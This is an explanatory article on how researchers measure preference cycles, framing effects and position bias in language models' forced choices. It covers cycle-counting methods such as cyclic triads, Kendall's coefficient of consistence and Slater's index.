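# Measuring preference cycles and frame-dependent choices in language models

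## Pairwise choices, cycles and frames

A preference cycle is a set of choices in which someone picks A over B, B over C, and then C over A. A choice is frame-dependent when it changes with the phrasing of the question even though the options stay the same. Psychologists and economists have studied both in people since the mid-twentieth century. Researchers now measure both in large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they have begun to treat a model's choices as evidence of what it prefers. Choices that form a cycle or depend on phrasing are weaker evidence of a preference.

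*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) uses "preference" to mean behaviour that looks as if an ordering of the options had produced it. The paper makes no claim about the mechanism inside the model, and the measurements don't require one.

### Forced choice and the win probability

In most of these studies, the researcher describes two options and the model has to name one, a method called forced choice. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) describe two possible states of the world, label them A and B, and ask the model to reply with only the letter of the one it would prefer. Economists call such answers stated preferences, because the researcher asks what the model would prefer and does not observe what it does when the choice has consequences.

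Suppose a model is offered three tasks: debugging a program, summarising a contract and translating a poem. A researcher asks which of the first two it would rather do, and it picks the program. Asked again in a fresh conversation, it may pick the contract, because language models usually generate text by randomly sampling each word from a probability distribution. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, observed that people also often vary their choices when they face the same two options repeatedly, even when nothing has changed their taste. He concluded that preference should be defined probabilistically, so that a person prefers x to y if they choose x more than half the time.

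The quantity to estimate is therefore the win probability, which is the probability that a model picks one option over another under a stated prompt and presentation order. If the model picks the program over the contract in 80 answers out of 100, the estimate is 0.8, and the program wins the pair. The definition includes the prompt and the order because either can change the probability. For instance, a model may tend to pick whichever option comes first.

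Forced choice doesn't allow "neither" or "I don't mind", so a model with no preference still returns an answer every time. Indifference shows up only over repeated trials, as a win probability near one half, and a researcher who asked once would mistake the answer for a preference.

### Rankings and cycles

Suppose the model picks the program over the contract 80 times out of 100, the contract over the poem 70 times, and the program over the poem 90 times. A preference graph shows these results with a point for each task and an arrow from the winner of each pair to the loser. Here the arrows run from program to contract, contract to poem, and program to poem, which is consistent with a single ranking, with the program first, the contract second and the poem last.

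The graph is complete, which means that every pair has a result. It is also transitive, which means that if one task beats a second and the second beats a third, the first also beats the third. With a finite number of items and no ties, a set of results with these two properties is equivalent to a ranking.

The item with the most wins beats every other item. If a rival beat it, then by transitivity the rival would also beat everything the leader beats, and so would have more wins than the leader, which is a contradiction. The leader therefore takes first place, and the same step is repeated with the remaining items. Because the list is finite, the procedure ends with every item ranked above all the items it beats. Conversely, in any ranking, "stands higher than" gives a result for every pair and is transitive. Where ties occur, the same conditions yield a ranking in which some items share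 a place.

A ranking can also be written as numbers. If the program gets 3, the contract 2 and the poem 1, the item with the higher number wins every comparison. Mazeika and colleagues note that any other numbers in the same order, such as 30, 2 and 1, would work equally well, so the numbers record only the order. In some statistical models, the distance between numbers also matters. The Bradley-Terry model, for example, gives each item one score and calculates the probability that one item beats another from the difference between their scores.

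If the model instead picks the poem over the program 60 times in 100, while the program still beats the contract and the contract still beats the poem, the arrows run from program to contract to poem and back to program. Each task has one win and one loss, so none ranks first. No numbers can fit these results either, because the program's number would have to be larger than the contract's, the contract's larger than the poem's, and the poem's larger than the program's, which would make the program's number larger than itself. Three items whose arrows run in a circle form a cyclic triad, the smallest possible cycle when every pair has a single winner.

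In *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (1988), Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe the problems that preference cycles cause. One problem is that a cycle has no best option, because every option loses to another. Another is that whoever sets the order of comparison can decide the outcome. If the model first compares the program with the poem and then compares the winner with the contract, it ends up choosing the contract. If it first compares the contract with the poem and then compares the winner with the program, it ends up choosing the program.

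The most famous penalty for cyclic preferences is the money pump. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a stamp collector has cyclic preferences over three stamps and will pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. After three swaps she has her original stamp back and is 30 cents poorer, and the dealer can begin again. The argument assumes that she can compare packages of stamps and money, and that she will still pay something for each swap whatever she has already spent. Similar assumptions may not hold for a model answering questions about hypothetical tasks, so the lack of a best option is probably the more relevant complaint here. Bar-Hillel and Margalit regard transitivity as a powerful requirement that other considerations can sometimes outweigh.

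### The same pair in another frame

The model that ranked the program above the contract and the contract above the poem had been asked which of two tasks it would rather do. The researcher now explains that it will do one task and skip the other, and asks which it would rather skip. The options are the same, since skipping one task means doing the other, but the model's preference between the contract and the poem reverses. Under the first wording, it chose the contract with a probability of 0.7. Under the second, it says it would skip the contract, and so do the poem, with a probability of 0.65.

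Each of the two wordings is a frame, or one way of presenting a choice to the model. A frame includes the wording, the order of the options, their labels, any role the prompt assigns to the model, and the description of the outcomes. The test needs equivalent frames, which keep the options and their consequences the same. If the second prompt had added that the contract was due in an hour, the model would have faced a different choice, and a different winner would not have been a fault. "Skip" is a fair counterpart to "do" only because the prompt said that the other task would go ahead.

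Within one frame, a model's choices should fit a ranking, and each pair should keep its winner across equivalent frames. The model in the example meets the first condition but not the second. If its other two pairs keep their winners, the "skip" wording also gives a perfect ranking (program, poem, contract), but a different one. A model that returned the same cycle under both wordings would meet only the second condition. Researchers therefore need a separate statistic for each.

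### Voters, gamblers and a hypothetical epidemic

Cycles entered the literature through voting. In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet showed that a majority can have cyclic preferences even when no voter does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* illustrates this result with three equal groups. Suppose three people rank the three tasks. The first ranks them program, contract, poem; the second ranks them contract, poem, program; and the third ranks them poem, program, contract. Two of the three prefer the program to the contract, two prefer the contract to the poem, and two prefer the poem to the program, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

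May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, applied the idea to individuals. He argued that circular preferences should be expected when a person judges by many criteria. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe his experiment, in which 62 college students chose between hypothetical marriage partners. The first candidate was very intelligent, plain and well off. The second was intelligent, very good looking and poor, and the third was fairly intelligent, good looking and rich. Each candidate beats one of the others on two of the three criteria. Seventeen students chose in a cycle, and all 17 cycles ran in the direction predicted by counting criteria. Careless answers would have produced some cycles in the opposite direction. The other 45 students ranked the candidates, 21 of them by intelligence alone.

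Tversky set out to produce cycles. He built five gambles in which the chance of winning rose in small steps from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. He expected some people to ignore the small difference in odds between neighbouring gambles and choose the bigger prize, but to choose the better odds when the gambles were far apart. He screened eighteen Harvard undergraduates in a preliminary session and kept the eight whose answers leaned that way. Each of them then faced every pair twenty times over five weekly sessions, with irrelevant gambles mixed in so that they would not remember their earlier answers. (A model that gets each question in a fresh conversation has no earlier answers to remember, which makes repeated testing much easier.) One student chose the bigger prize 75 to 85 percent of the time for each pair of neighbours, but chose the last gamble, which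 had the best odds, over the first 85 percent of the time. For six of the eight, the majority choices fitted no ranking, and for five of those the misfit was statistically significant. Tversky was testing whether reliable cycles could occur at all, and because he selected his subjects, his results are little guide to how common such people are.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober disputed even that reading in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). They reexamined his data and those of more than 20 other studies, and argued that much of the evidence is consistent with preferences that are transitive at every moment but change over time. Their example is an academic adviser who always picks the meeting place closest to her classroom, and who teaches in a different building on each of three days. She ranks the places by distance each day, but over the three days she chooses each place over the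 next two thirds of the time, which forms a cycle. The rankings of different voters can combine in the same way in Condorcet's electorate, and so could the shifting preferences behind any cycle in a language model's pooled answers.

Research on framing began later and separately. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students how to respond to a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and 72 percent took the certain option. Another group chose between the same two programmes described in terms of deaths, with 400 people dying for certain or a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, and 22 percent took the certain option. Tversky and Kahneman argued that a rational preference should not reverse when the frame changes, just as two mountains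 do not change height when seen from a different place. By "frame" they meant the decision-maker's own conception of the problem, which the wording only partly controls. In work on language models, the word usually refers to the prompt itself, which an experimenter can vary.

### Why measure this in language models

Mazeika and colleagues argue that current models have acquired their own value systems in training, and that safety depends on these as well as on capabilities. Their evidence is largely that a model's forced choices fit a single utility scale, so their claim depends on the structure of those choices. That structure also matters for model welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that people ought to take into account. If a model did have interests, its choices among tasks might be evidence of them, but not useful evidence if the preferred task changed whenever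 the model was asked which task to skip instead of which to do.

Other reasons are practical and apply whether or not a model has an inner life. Developers use models to judge which of two answers is better, then use the verdicts to rank competing systems. If the verdicts contain cycles, no ranking can agree with all of them. Chawla and colleagues cite earlier work in which the rankings depended on which system was the baseline. They also note that models stand in for survey respondents, help with peer review and answer ethical questions. Unstable choices matter in these uses even if the average looks sensible, because a user sees only one answer.

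The stakes are higher when models advise on decisions in medicine, hiring or criminal justice. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) imagine a model choosing among three military targets of equal value. Striking the first would make civilians watch soldiers die, striking the second would damage allies' tanks, and striking the third would destroy a religious site. The model judges the first worse than the second, the second worse than the third, and the third worse than the first, giving a plausible moral reason each time. It cannot have reached all three judgments by ranking the wrongs by how bad they are. Wasson and colleagues therefore treat transitivity as a minimum condition for saying that a model weighs moral values, though they state that a model could meet it through a process with no moral content.

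## From a model's answers to a preference graph

To build a preference graph, a researcher chooses the items, writes a question, shows the model each pair in both orders, collects the answers, turns them into win probabilities, and draws the arrows. Choices at each step can add or remove cycles, so two researchers could report different cycle counts for the same model.

### Items, questions and consequences

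A set of n items has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The seven moral principles that Wasson and colleagues compared make 21 pairs, and the 50 items in each dataset of Chawla and colleagues make 1,225. The 500 items that Mazeika and colleagues used make 124,750 pairs. Each item is a short description of an event, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 percent.

The items also determine how many of the choices are close. When Chawla and colleagues asked models which of two US cities has more people, they left out cities whose populations were within 3,000 of one already selected, because differences that small fall within the error of the census estimates. A researcher studying preferences has no such figures, so can't screen out near-ties in advance.

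The standard question, used in Mazeika and colleagues' forced-choice prompt, is "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" Other researchers ask for a judgement instead. Wasson and colleagues asked which of two situations is morally worse, and Chawla and colleagues asked which joke is funnier and which person to sacrifice in a runaway-car dilemma.

The meaning of an arrow depends on the question. In the car dilemma, the "winner" is the person the model sacrifices, so the people it protects least rank highest. Reversing every arrow doesn't change the number of cycles. But a researcher comparing answers to a "do" question with answers to a "skip" question must first reverse one set, or every stable preference will look like a reversal.

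Saying that it would prefer a kayak has no consequences for a model, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made models carry out the task they picked. The model writes A or B on the first line of its reply and then answers a question, converts a list of temperatures, or starts on a piece of professional work, depending on its choice. Wang and colleagues call these choices revealed preferences, by analogy with experiments in which people receive what they choose.

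The analogy is imperfect, because nobody knows whether a long or dull task burdens a model at all. The model also writes its letter before doing any of the work, so at the moment of choice the only difference from a hypothetical question is that the prompt says the work will follow. Still, the design shows which task a model takes up when offered both, while an answer to a hypothetical question only predicts this.

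### Reading an answer

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. A setting called temperature controls how the software picks each token. At temperature 1 it draws each token with the probability the model gave it, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token.

Asking about each pair once at temperature 0 takes the least compute. If the whole answer is a single token, this gives the option that would win most often under repeated sampling. It doesn't show the margin, so a win probability of 0.51 produces the same arrow as one of 0.99. When comparing frames, a shift from 0.51 to 0.49 therefore counts as a change of winner, while a much larger shift from 0.99 to 0.51 leaves the arrow unchanged. Repeating the question at temperature 0 also wouldn't show how much the answers normally vary. If the model reasons before answering,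 temperature 0 produces only one line of reasoning, and its conclusion may not be the most common one.

Repeated sampling avoids these problems and works with any model. Mazeika and colleagues asked most of their prompts ten times at temperature 1. The drawback is sampling error. If the true win probability is 0.6, a majority of ten answers will be for the wrong option about 17 percent of the time, and the answers will split evenly another 20 percent. A single answer will be wrong 40 percent of the time. Wrong arrows can create cycles among items that the true win probabilities put in a consistent order. They can also make the winner appear to change between two frames when the frame had no effect.

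Collecting more answers reduces both errors, and repeating the same prompt shows how much variation to expect. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a set of political science replications, the model under test picked the same winner in 98.6 percent of 493 repeated comparisons.

Wasson and colleagues labelled the options 1 and 2, so that a single token could express the choice, and read each label's probability directly instead of sampling replies. If "1" has a probability of 0.72 and "2" has 0.18, the first option's win probability is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18), or 0.8. This calculation ignores every other reply, but the two labels' combined probability averaged at least 98 percent in every model they tested. One query gives the exact win probability, so any cycle in the resulting graph comes from the model's probabilities and not from sampling error.

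The figure is exact only for an answer given without reasoning. Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off in the models they tested, and they cite earlier work in which models reached different conclusions when allowed to elaborate first. They had to leave out Anthropic's Claude because it doesn't provide token probabilities.

Reasoning can also change how many cycles appear. In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) had models judge which of two summaries was more coherent. When Mistral-7B, a small model, answered directly, 95.1 percent of the sampled sets of five summaries contained no cycle. That share fell to 64.7 percent when it reasoned first. Liu and colleagues suspect that reasoning led the model to apply different standards to different pairs. Mistral-7B dates from 2023, before developers trained models specifically to reason, so the result may not hold for current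 models.

### Presentation order

Position bias is a tendency to pick an option because of where it appears in the prompt. Its size and direction vary widely. Wang and colleagues estimated how strongly each of 20 models would favour one position when two options were equally attractive. For professional tasks, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by 257 to 1. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 favoured the first by about 3 to 1 for professional tasks, but the second by about 5 to 1 for questions. The average bias for professional tasks, in either direction, was roughly 1.8 to 1 among models that reason before answering and 11 to 1 among the rest.

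The bias can change between runs. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5, when choosing between two texts, picked the first one 11 percent of the time in one run and 49 percent in another run of the same comparison on the same day.

A model may pick the first and second options equally often and still be affected by their order. In *PerSo* (2026), a test in which models choose between two persuaders, 12 of 15 models picked the first option between 45 and 58 percent of the time. Biases in opposite directions on different pairs would cancel out in such a figure, so only asking each pair in both orders reveals them. In one of the two studies in *JEV versus LLMs*, the model had almost no overall lean towards either position, yet about 8.5 percent of its winners changed when the options were swapped.

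The usual remedy, called counterbalancing, is to ask in both orders equally often and average the results. Suppose the model from the earlier example picks the program over the contract 95 times out of 100 when the program comes first and 65 times when it comes second. The average is 0.8, and the model prefers the program in both orders. Suppose it also picks the contract over the poem 95 times when the contract comes first and 45 times when it comes second. The model then picks the poem more often than not when the poem comes first, but the average of 0.7 hides this by suggesting a fairly clear preference for the contract. Wasson and colleagues analysed the two orders separately to keep such reversals visible.

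If the first option is always labelled A, swapping the options doesn't separate a bias towards the first position from a bias towards the letter A. Chawla and colleagues therefore drew the two labels for each pair at random from the alphabet.

Wang and colleagues randomised the order of the options on each trial. They added a term to the Bradley-Terry model to remove position bias from their preference scores, but counted cycles from the raw choices, so position bias can contribute to those cycles. They argue that the choices are incoherent whether the cause is position or inconsistent values. That is true of the choices as a whole, but a cycle that exists only because an option came first isn't evidence about how the model values that option.

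Mazeika and colleagues interpret position bias differently, as a model's way of expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't allow "neither". Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered A in both orders. It also chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000, in both orders. Averaging over the two orders gives the $3,000 option a win probability of one half. Across many models, this averaging made a fitted utility scale better at predicting held-out choices. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, also found that position bias was concentrated where the two options were close in value.

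But a model with a slight preference for the car and a strong habit of answering A would have given the same answers. So an average of one half means that the method detected no preference, though a weak one may still exist.

### Ties, refusals and missing pairs

A pair has no winner if its estimated win probability is exactly one half, which is common with few samples. If a model is indifferent between two options, ten answers will split evenly about a quarter of the time, and otherwise the winner is random. An odd number of answers prevents ties, but the direction of the arrow between two such options is then always random.

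When a pair is tied, researchers can leave it without an arrow, which removes every triad containing that pair from the count. They can also choose a winner at random, which adds cycles. Or they can give the win to whichever item comes earlier in their list, as Liu and colleagues do, which biases the graph towards a ranking that isn't in the model's answers.

Discarding refusals causes a similar problem. Chawla and colleagues discarded any reply that didn't name one of the two options. Suppose a model refuses 90 times out of 100, picks the program 8 times and the contract twice. Without the refusals, the program's win probability is 0.8, the same as for a model that answered all 100 times and picked the program 80 times.

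Some models output a choice along with a statement that it is random. To allow for this, Chawla and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which a share α of the answers are coin flips. If an option wins with probability q in the remaining answers, it wins overall with probability α/2 + (1 − α)q. With α at 0.9 and q at 0.8, this is 0.53. The arrow still points the same way, but finding its direction takes many more samples.

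Dropping answers can also bias the later statistics. Models probably refuse most often when the choice is difficult. If the researcher excludes pairs with too few answers, the remaining pairs are the easier ones, and cycles and changes of winner between frames will look rarer than they are. Reporting the refusal rate for each frame would at least show where this might have happened. Human data have the same weakness. Raters in Chawla and colleagues' joke dataset could answer that neither joke was funnier, but the researchers removed those answers, which makes the raters look more decisive than they were.

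Some pairs have no answers because nobody asked about them. A triad can be checked for a cycle only if all three of its pairs have a result, so if a researcher asks about a random tenth of the pairs, only about one triad in a thousand is complete. A measure that only checks whether a triad contains a cycle, such as the one Liu and colleagues use, counts an incomplete triad as having none.

The choice of pairs matters as well as the number. Mazeika and colleagues began with a random set of pairs, fitted a utility to each item, and then asked mainly about pairs whose utilities were close and whose items had appeared in few comparisons. This estimates utilities efficiently, but it selects near-ties, where cycles are most likely. They also describe an optional step that fills in missing pairs with the fitted model's confident predictions. Three arrows filled in this way can never form a cycle,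 because they all come from the same utilities, so a cycle count should exclude them.

Wang and colleagues paired their 200 questions, 20 from each of ten categories, in a fixed pattern. They compared the first question in each category only with the first in every other category, the second only with the second, and so on. This takes 900 comparisons instead of the 19,900 needed to cover every pair, and it produces 20 groups of ten questions in which every pair has a result. The groups contain 2,400 complete triads. But the model never chooses between two questions from the same category. Those choices may be the hardest, so the design could understate how often cycles occur.

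### A model that always picks the first option

A model that always picks the first option, whatever it is, can appear to have consistent preferences. If a researcher lists three tasks as program, contract, poem, and always shows the earlier one first, the program beats both of the others and the contract beats the poem. The resulting ranking has no cycles, but it only reproduces the order of the researcher's list. The same happens with any number of items. If the researcher rewords the question and keeps the order, every winner stays the same, so the model also appears completely stable across frames.

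If a model always picks the task listed first, and the researcher tosses a coin once for each pair to decide the order, each arrow depends only on the coin. The three arrows in a triad can then point in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 equally likely ways, and two of these form a cycle, one in each direction. On average, 25 percent of triads are cyclic, the same as for a model that answers at random. Tossing the coin again for every repeated answer doesn't solve the problem, because the winner of each pair is then the task that happened to come first more often.

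If the researcher shows each pair equally often in both orders and averages the results, every task wins exactly half the time, so the model looks indifferent between all of them. No pair has an arrow, so there are no complete triads, and the share that are cyclic is undefined rather than zero. The result then depends on the rule for ties. Giving ties to the earlier item brings back the perfect ranking, and tossing a coin brings back the 25 percent share of cyclic triads. The researcher can see that the model is choosing by position only by analyzing the two orders separately, which gives two perfect rankings, each the reverse of the other.

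No real model is likely to be this extreme, but Mistral-7B shows part of the pattern. Liu and colleagues built their graphs by asking about each pair once, in list order. For Mistral-7B, 95.1 percent of five-summary sets had no cycle, compared with the 12 percent that random arrows would give. But when they swapped the order of the two summaries, the model chose the same winner in only 59.9 percent of pairs. Some of its apparent consistency may therefore have come from the order of the list.

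## Counting cycles in a preference graph

The cycle rate is the share of fully compared triads that are cyclic. A triad is fully compared if all three of its pairs have a winner. If no pair is missing or tied, n items make C(n,3) = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 fully compared triads, so five items make 10 and fifty make 19,600. The cycle rate is the probability that a fully compared triad drawn at random has no best option.

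### Counting from win totals

In a complete graph, a researcher can find the number of cyclic triads without inspecting any of them. If a triad fits a ranking, exactly one of its items beats the other two. An item with s wins holds that position in s(s − 1)/2 triads, because that is the number of ways to choose two items from the s it beats. Adding up these numbers for all the items counts every triad that fits a ranking once, and the triads left over are cyclic:

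cyclic triads = C(n,3) − the sum of s(s − 1)/2 over all items

When the program, the contract and the poem formed a cycle, each had one win, so the sum was 0 and the single triad was cyclic. When they formed a ranking, the win totals were 2, 1 and 0, so the sum was 1 and no triad was cyclic. *Counting Tournaments with a Specified Number of Circular Triads* (Harris and McShane, 2024) gives the formula as a standard theorem. In mathematics, a "tournament" is a graph in which every pair has exactly one arrow, as when every player meets every other and no match is drawn. If some pairs are missing or tied, the formula does not work and the researcher has to check the triads individually.

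Cycles can also run through four or more items, but a complete graph that has any cycle also has a cyclic triad. Suppose a beats b, b beats c, c beats d, and d beats a. If c beats a, then a, b and c form a cyclic triad. If a beats c, then a, c and d form one. In a longer cycle, comparing the first and third items gives either a cyclic triad or a cycle with one item fewer, and repeating this step eventually gives a cyclic triad. So a complete graph with no cyclic triads has no cycles and is a ranking.

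This argument fails if nobody compared a with c. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between numbers, baby names and invented cities. For their main dataset, they arranged about 200 items of each type in a random ring and compared each item only with its two neighbours. This suited their aim of finding which features models favour, such as larger numbers or names that begin with a vowel. But the ring contains no complete triad, so a cycle rate can't be calculated from these answers. The only possible cycle runs through every item in the ring.

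### The coefficient of consistence

The number of cyclic triads is hard to interpret alone because larger sets can contain more of them. In 1940 the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed dividing it by the largest number possible. The count is highest when the wins are spread as evenly as possible, since that minimizes the sum in the formula. The maximum is (n³ − n)/24 if n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 if n is even. Their coefficient of consistence is 1 minus the ratio of the observed count to this maximum, so a ranking scores 1 and the most cyclic graph possible scores 0.

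One of their examples was a dog choosing between six foods. The University of Tübingen reproduces the results in the documentation for a statistics program. Meat and chocolate each won four comparisons, biscuit, pear and cheese won two each, and apple won one. The formula gives 20 − 15 = 5 cyclic triads out of a possible 8, and a coefficient of 0.375. A comment in the documentation calls this "moderate consistency", but tossing a coin for each pair would also produce five cyclic triads on average, because each of the 20 triads has a one in four chance of being cyclic.

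Random arrows give an average coefficient of 3/(n + 1) for an odd number of items n and 3/(n + 2) for an even number, which is 0.5 for five items, 0.375 for six and about 0.06 for fifty. A coefficient of zero therefore doesn't mean that the choices were random. A coefficient of 0.375 would be clear evidence of structure in a set of fifty items, but not in the dog's case, because it is the random average for six items.

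### Reversing one arrow

Four of the dog's five cyclic triads include the same odd result, in which apple beat meat. A single answer can create several cyclic triads even in a smaller graph. When the choices among five items follow the ranking a, b, c, d, e, the win totals are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Reversing only the arrow between a and e, so that e beats a, changes the totals to 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1. The number of cyclic triads is then 10 − (3 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 3, and each consists of a, e and one of the items between them. The maximum for five items is 5, so the coefficient is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

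Nine of the ten answers in this graph fit the original ranking, yet the graph looks worse than random by both measures. Its cycle rate is 30 percent, compared with an average of 25 percent for coin tosses, and its coefficient is 0.4, compared with 0.5.

Restoring that arrow and reversing the one between a and b instead gives win totals of 3, 4, 2, 1 and 0. There are no cyclic triads, because the result is another ranking: b, a, c, d, e. In general, reversing one arrow in a ranking creates one cyclic triad for every item ranked between the two it connects. With fifty items, a single answer that reverses the arrow between the first and last creates 48 cyclic triads, though these are only about 0.24 percent of all triads.

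### Slater's index

Another way to measure inconsistency is to count the fewest arrows that would have to change direction to leave a ranking. This number is called Slater's index, after P. Slater, who introduced it in 1961 (Belkhechine, Ben Salha and Romdhane, 2026, *Indecomposable tournaments with minimum Slater index*). It is 1 when only the arrow between a and e is reversed, and 0 when only the arrow between a and b is reversed. For the dog it is 2, because reversing apple's win over meat still leaves a cycle among biscuit, pear and cheese.

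The index is also the number of answers that disagree with the best-fitting ranking. *Tournament Ranking* (Song, Yang and Zang, 2026) describes the same problem in terms of sport, where these disagreements are upsets, in which a lower-ranked player beats a higher-ranked one. Computer scientists call the arrows for these answers a minimum feedback arc set. They usually define it as the smallest set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycles, but in a complete graph the smallest number to remove is the same as the smallest number to reverse.

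Two graphs can have the same number of cyclic triads but different values of Slater's index. If we start again from the ranking a, b, c, d, e and reverse the arrows between a and c and between c and e, we get the same win totals as before: 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1. There are therefore still three cyclic triads, and the coefficient is still 0.4. But Slater's index is now 2. The triads a, b, c and c, d, e are both cyclic and share no arrow, so reversing one arrow can't remove both cycles. Harris and McShane point out that these win totals belong to two structurally different graphs, and no measure calculated from win totals alone can distinguish them.

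For five items, Slater's index always equals the largest number of cycles that share no arrows, a result that Song and colleagues credit to two independent proofs. In larger graphs, this number is only a lower limit on the reversals needed to produce a ranking.

The cycle rate gives more weight to a reversal the further apart the two items are, which is reasonable if the concern is how often a user would face three options with no best one. Slater's index counts every reversal once. If the model misread one question, or the researcher's software misread one reply, the index is only 1, while the number of cyclic triads may be large. But the index also counts a reversal between the first and last items the same as one between items two places apart, and most people would probably find the first-to-last reversal more troubling.

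Slater's index is also much harder to compute. Counting triads in a complete graph takes one pass through the arrows, which is quick even for 500 items. Finding Slater's index is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large graph, and most computer scientists doubt one exists. *Computing Slater Rankings Using Similarities Among Candidates* (Conitzer, 2006) proves that the problem is NP-hard even without ties. It also shows that a program can split the problem into smaller ones when some options compare similarly with the rest, which sometimes speeds up the search drastically. Approximation methods can get within any chosen percentage of the true minimum, though greater precision takes longer.

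None of this matters for small sets, because a computer can check every possible ranking. Eight items have only 40,320. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, found the exact minimum for sets of eight summaries, which four language models had compared in pairs. They hoped that the best-fitting ranking would agree with human ratings better than a simple ranking by wins, but cycles were rare, which left little to correct. When the models judged coherence, the best-fitting ranking agreed better for one model, worse for another, and equally well for the other two.

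### The size of the set

Some researchers report the share of item sets that contain no cycle. This share depends heavily on the size of the sets. A set of n items has C(n,2) pairs, and the arrow for each pair can point either way, so there are 2^C(n,2) possible graphs. Of these, n! have no cycle, one for each ranking of the items. If every arrow is random, the chance of getting no cycle is therefore n!/2^C(n,2).

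| Items | Triads | Average number cyclic if arrows are random | Largest number cyclic | Chance that random arrows form a ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 75% |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 2.5 | 5 | 11.7% |
| 6 | 20 | 5 | 8 | 2.2% |
| 7 | 35 | 8.75 | 14 | 0.24% |
| 8 | 56 | 14 | 20 | 0.015% |

A model that answered at random would produce no cycles three times out of four when comparing three options, but only about once in 416 times when comparing seven. Its average cycle rate would be 25 percent in both cases. Finding no cycles among the seven moral principles that Wasson and colleagues compared would therefore be strong evidence against random answers, while the same result with three principles would be almost no evidence.

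The same effect applies to models whose answers are far from random. Liu and colleagues reported the share of five-summary sets without a cycle. With sets of seven drawn from the same answers, that share would have been the same or lower, because a set of seven has no cycle only if every group of five within it has none.

The expected cycle rate doesn't depend on set size when the arrows are random, but it can when they aren't. Adding items that every model ranks clearly, such as a large sum of money and a painful illness, adds triads that are almost never cyclic, so the rate falls even if the model answers the original questions exactly as before. Comparing two models is safest when both have judged the same items. The 25 percent benchmark applies only to answers chosen by coin toss, so a model that has a ranking but answers noisily needs a different benchmark.

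### Choosing a denominator

Gupta and Kumar show that a small share of cyclic triads can affect a large share of documents. They used 30 documents with eight summaries each, which gives 56 triads per document. When Llama 3.1 70B judged coherence, only 0.8 percent of all triads were cyclic, but 33 percent of the documents had at least one cyclic triad. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 1.4 percent and 47 percent. The document figures are much higher because each document has 56 triads, so a 1 percent rate amounts to about one cyclic triad for every two documents.

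Cycle rates also varied widely between documents. Mistral Small had a cycle rate of 4.1 percent overall, but on its worst document 17 of the 56 triads (30.4 percent) were cyclic. Gupta and Kumar recommend reporting the share of documents with a cycle and the spread of the rates as well as their average. That is sensible for anyone using a model as a judge, although the share of documents with a cycle would rise if each document had more summaries.

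*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts items instead of triads. It reports the share of all items that belong to a group of three or more in which you can get from any item to any other by following the arrows. This share was 68 percent when the model Qwen2.5-Max judged answers to general questions. In the five-item example with a and e reversed, the arrows lead from a through b, c, d and e and back to a, so the share would be 100 percent, while the cycle rate is 30 percent and only 10 percent of the arrows need reversing.

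Cycle counts also differ in whether they include every fully compared triad. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster list the items of each triad as a, b and c, and score it only if the first two results form a chain, with a beating b and b beating c, or the reverse. They then check whether the third result agrees. Of the eight ways the arrows can point, four form a chain, and two of those are cycles. A model that answered at random would therefore fail this test 50 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent if every triad counted.

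The proportional difference is even greater when cycles are rare. Every cyclic triad passes the filter, but a triad that fits a ranking passes only if b is in the middle. If the order of the list is unrelated to the model's ranking, that happens a third of the time. The same answers then give a cycle rate of 1 percent but a failure rate of about 2.9 percent.

Large graphs often have too many triads to check, or too many missing pairs for the formula. Mazeika and colleagues sampled triads at random and reported the proportion that were cyclic. With 1,000 independent triads and a true rate of 1 percent, the estimate would usually fall between about 0.4 and 1.6 percent. This sampling error matters little when comparing a weak model with a strong one, but it could easily reverse the ranking of two strong ones. Random sampling also doesn't correct for a set of pairs that favours near-ties.

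### Ties

Allowing ties makes published rates even harder to compare. Suppose a judge prefers x to y and y to z, but calls x and z equal. A researcher who leaves tied pairs without an arrow would drop this triad from the count. *TrustJudge* (2025), a paper about language models as judges, counts it as a violation because x should have beaten z. It also lets the researcher choose the size of the subsets to check, and counts a whole subset as inconsistent if it contains a violation. Larger subsets give higher rates for the reason explained above.

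Yu and colleagues record a tie whenever the verdict changes with the order of the two answers, and draw it as an arrow in both directions. If a beats b and both tie with c, the arrows lead from a to b, from b to c and from c back to a, so all three items count as inconsistent. But a judge that can't tell close answers apart could easily produce this pattern. If the quality of c is between that of a and b, the judge might detect the difference between a and b but miss the smaller differences between each of them and c. Some of the 68 percent may therefore reflect ties and position bias rather than cycles of strict preferences.

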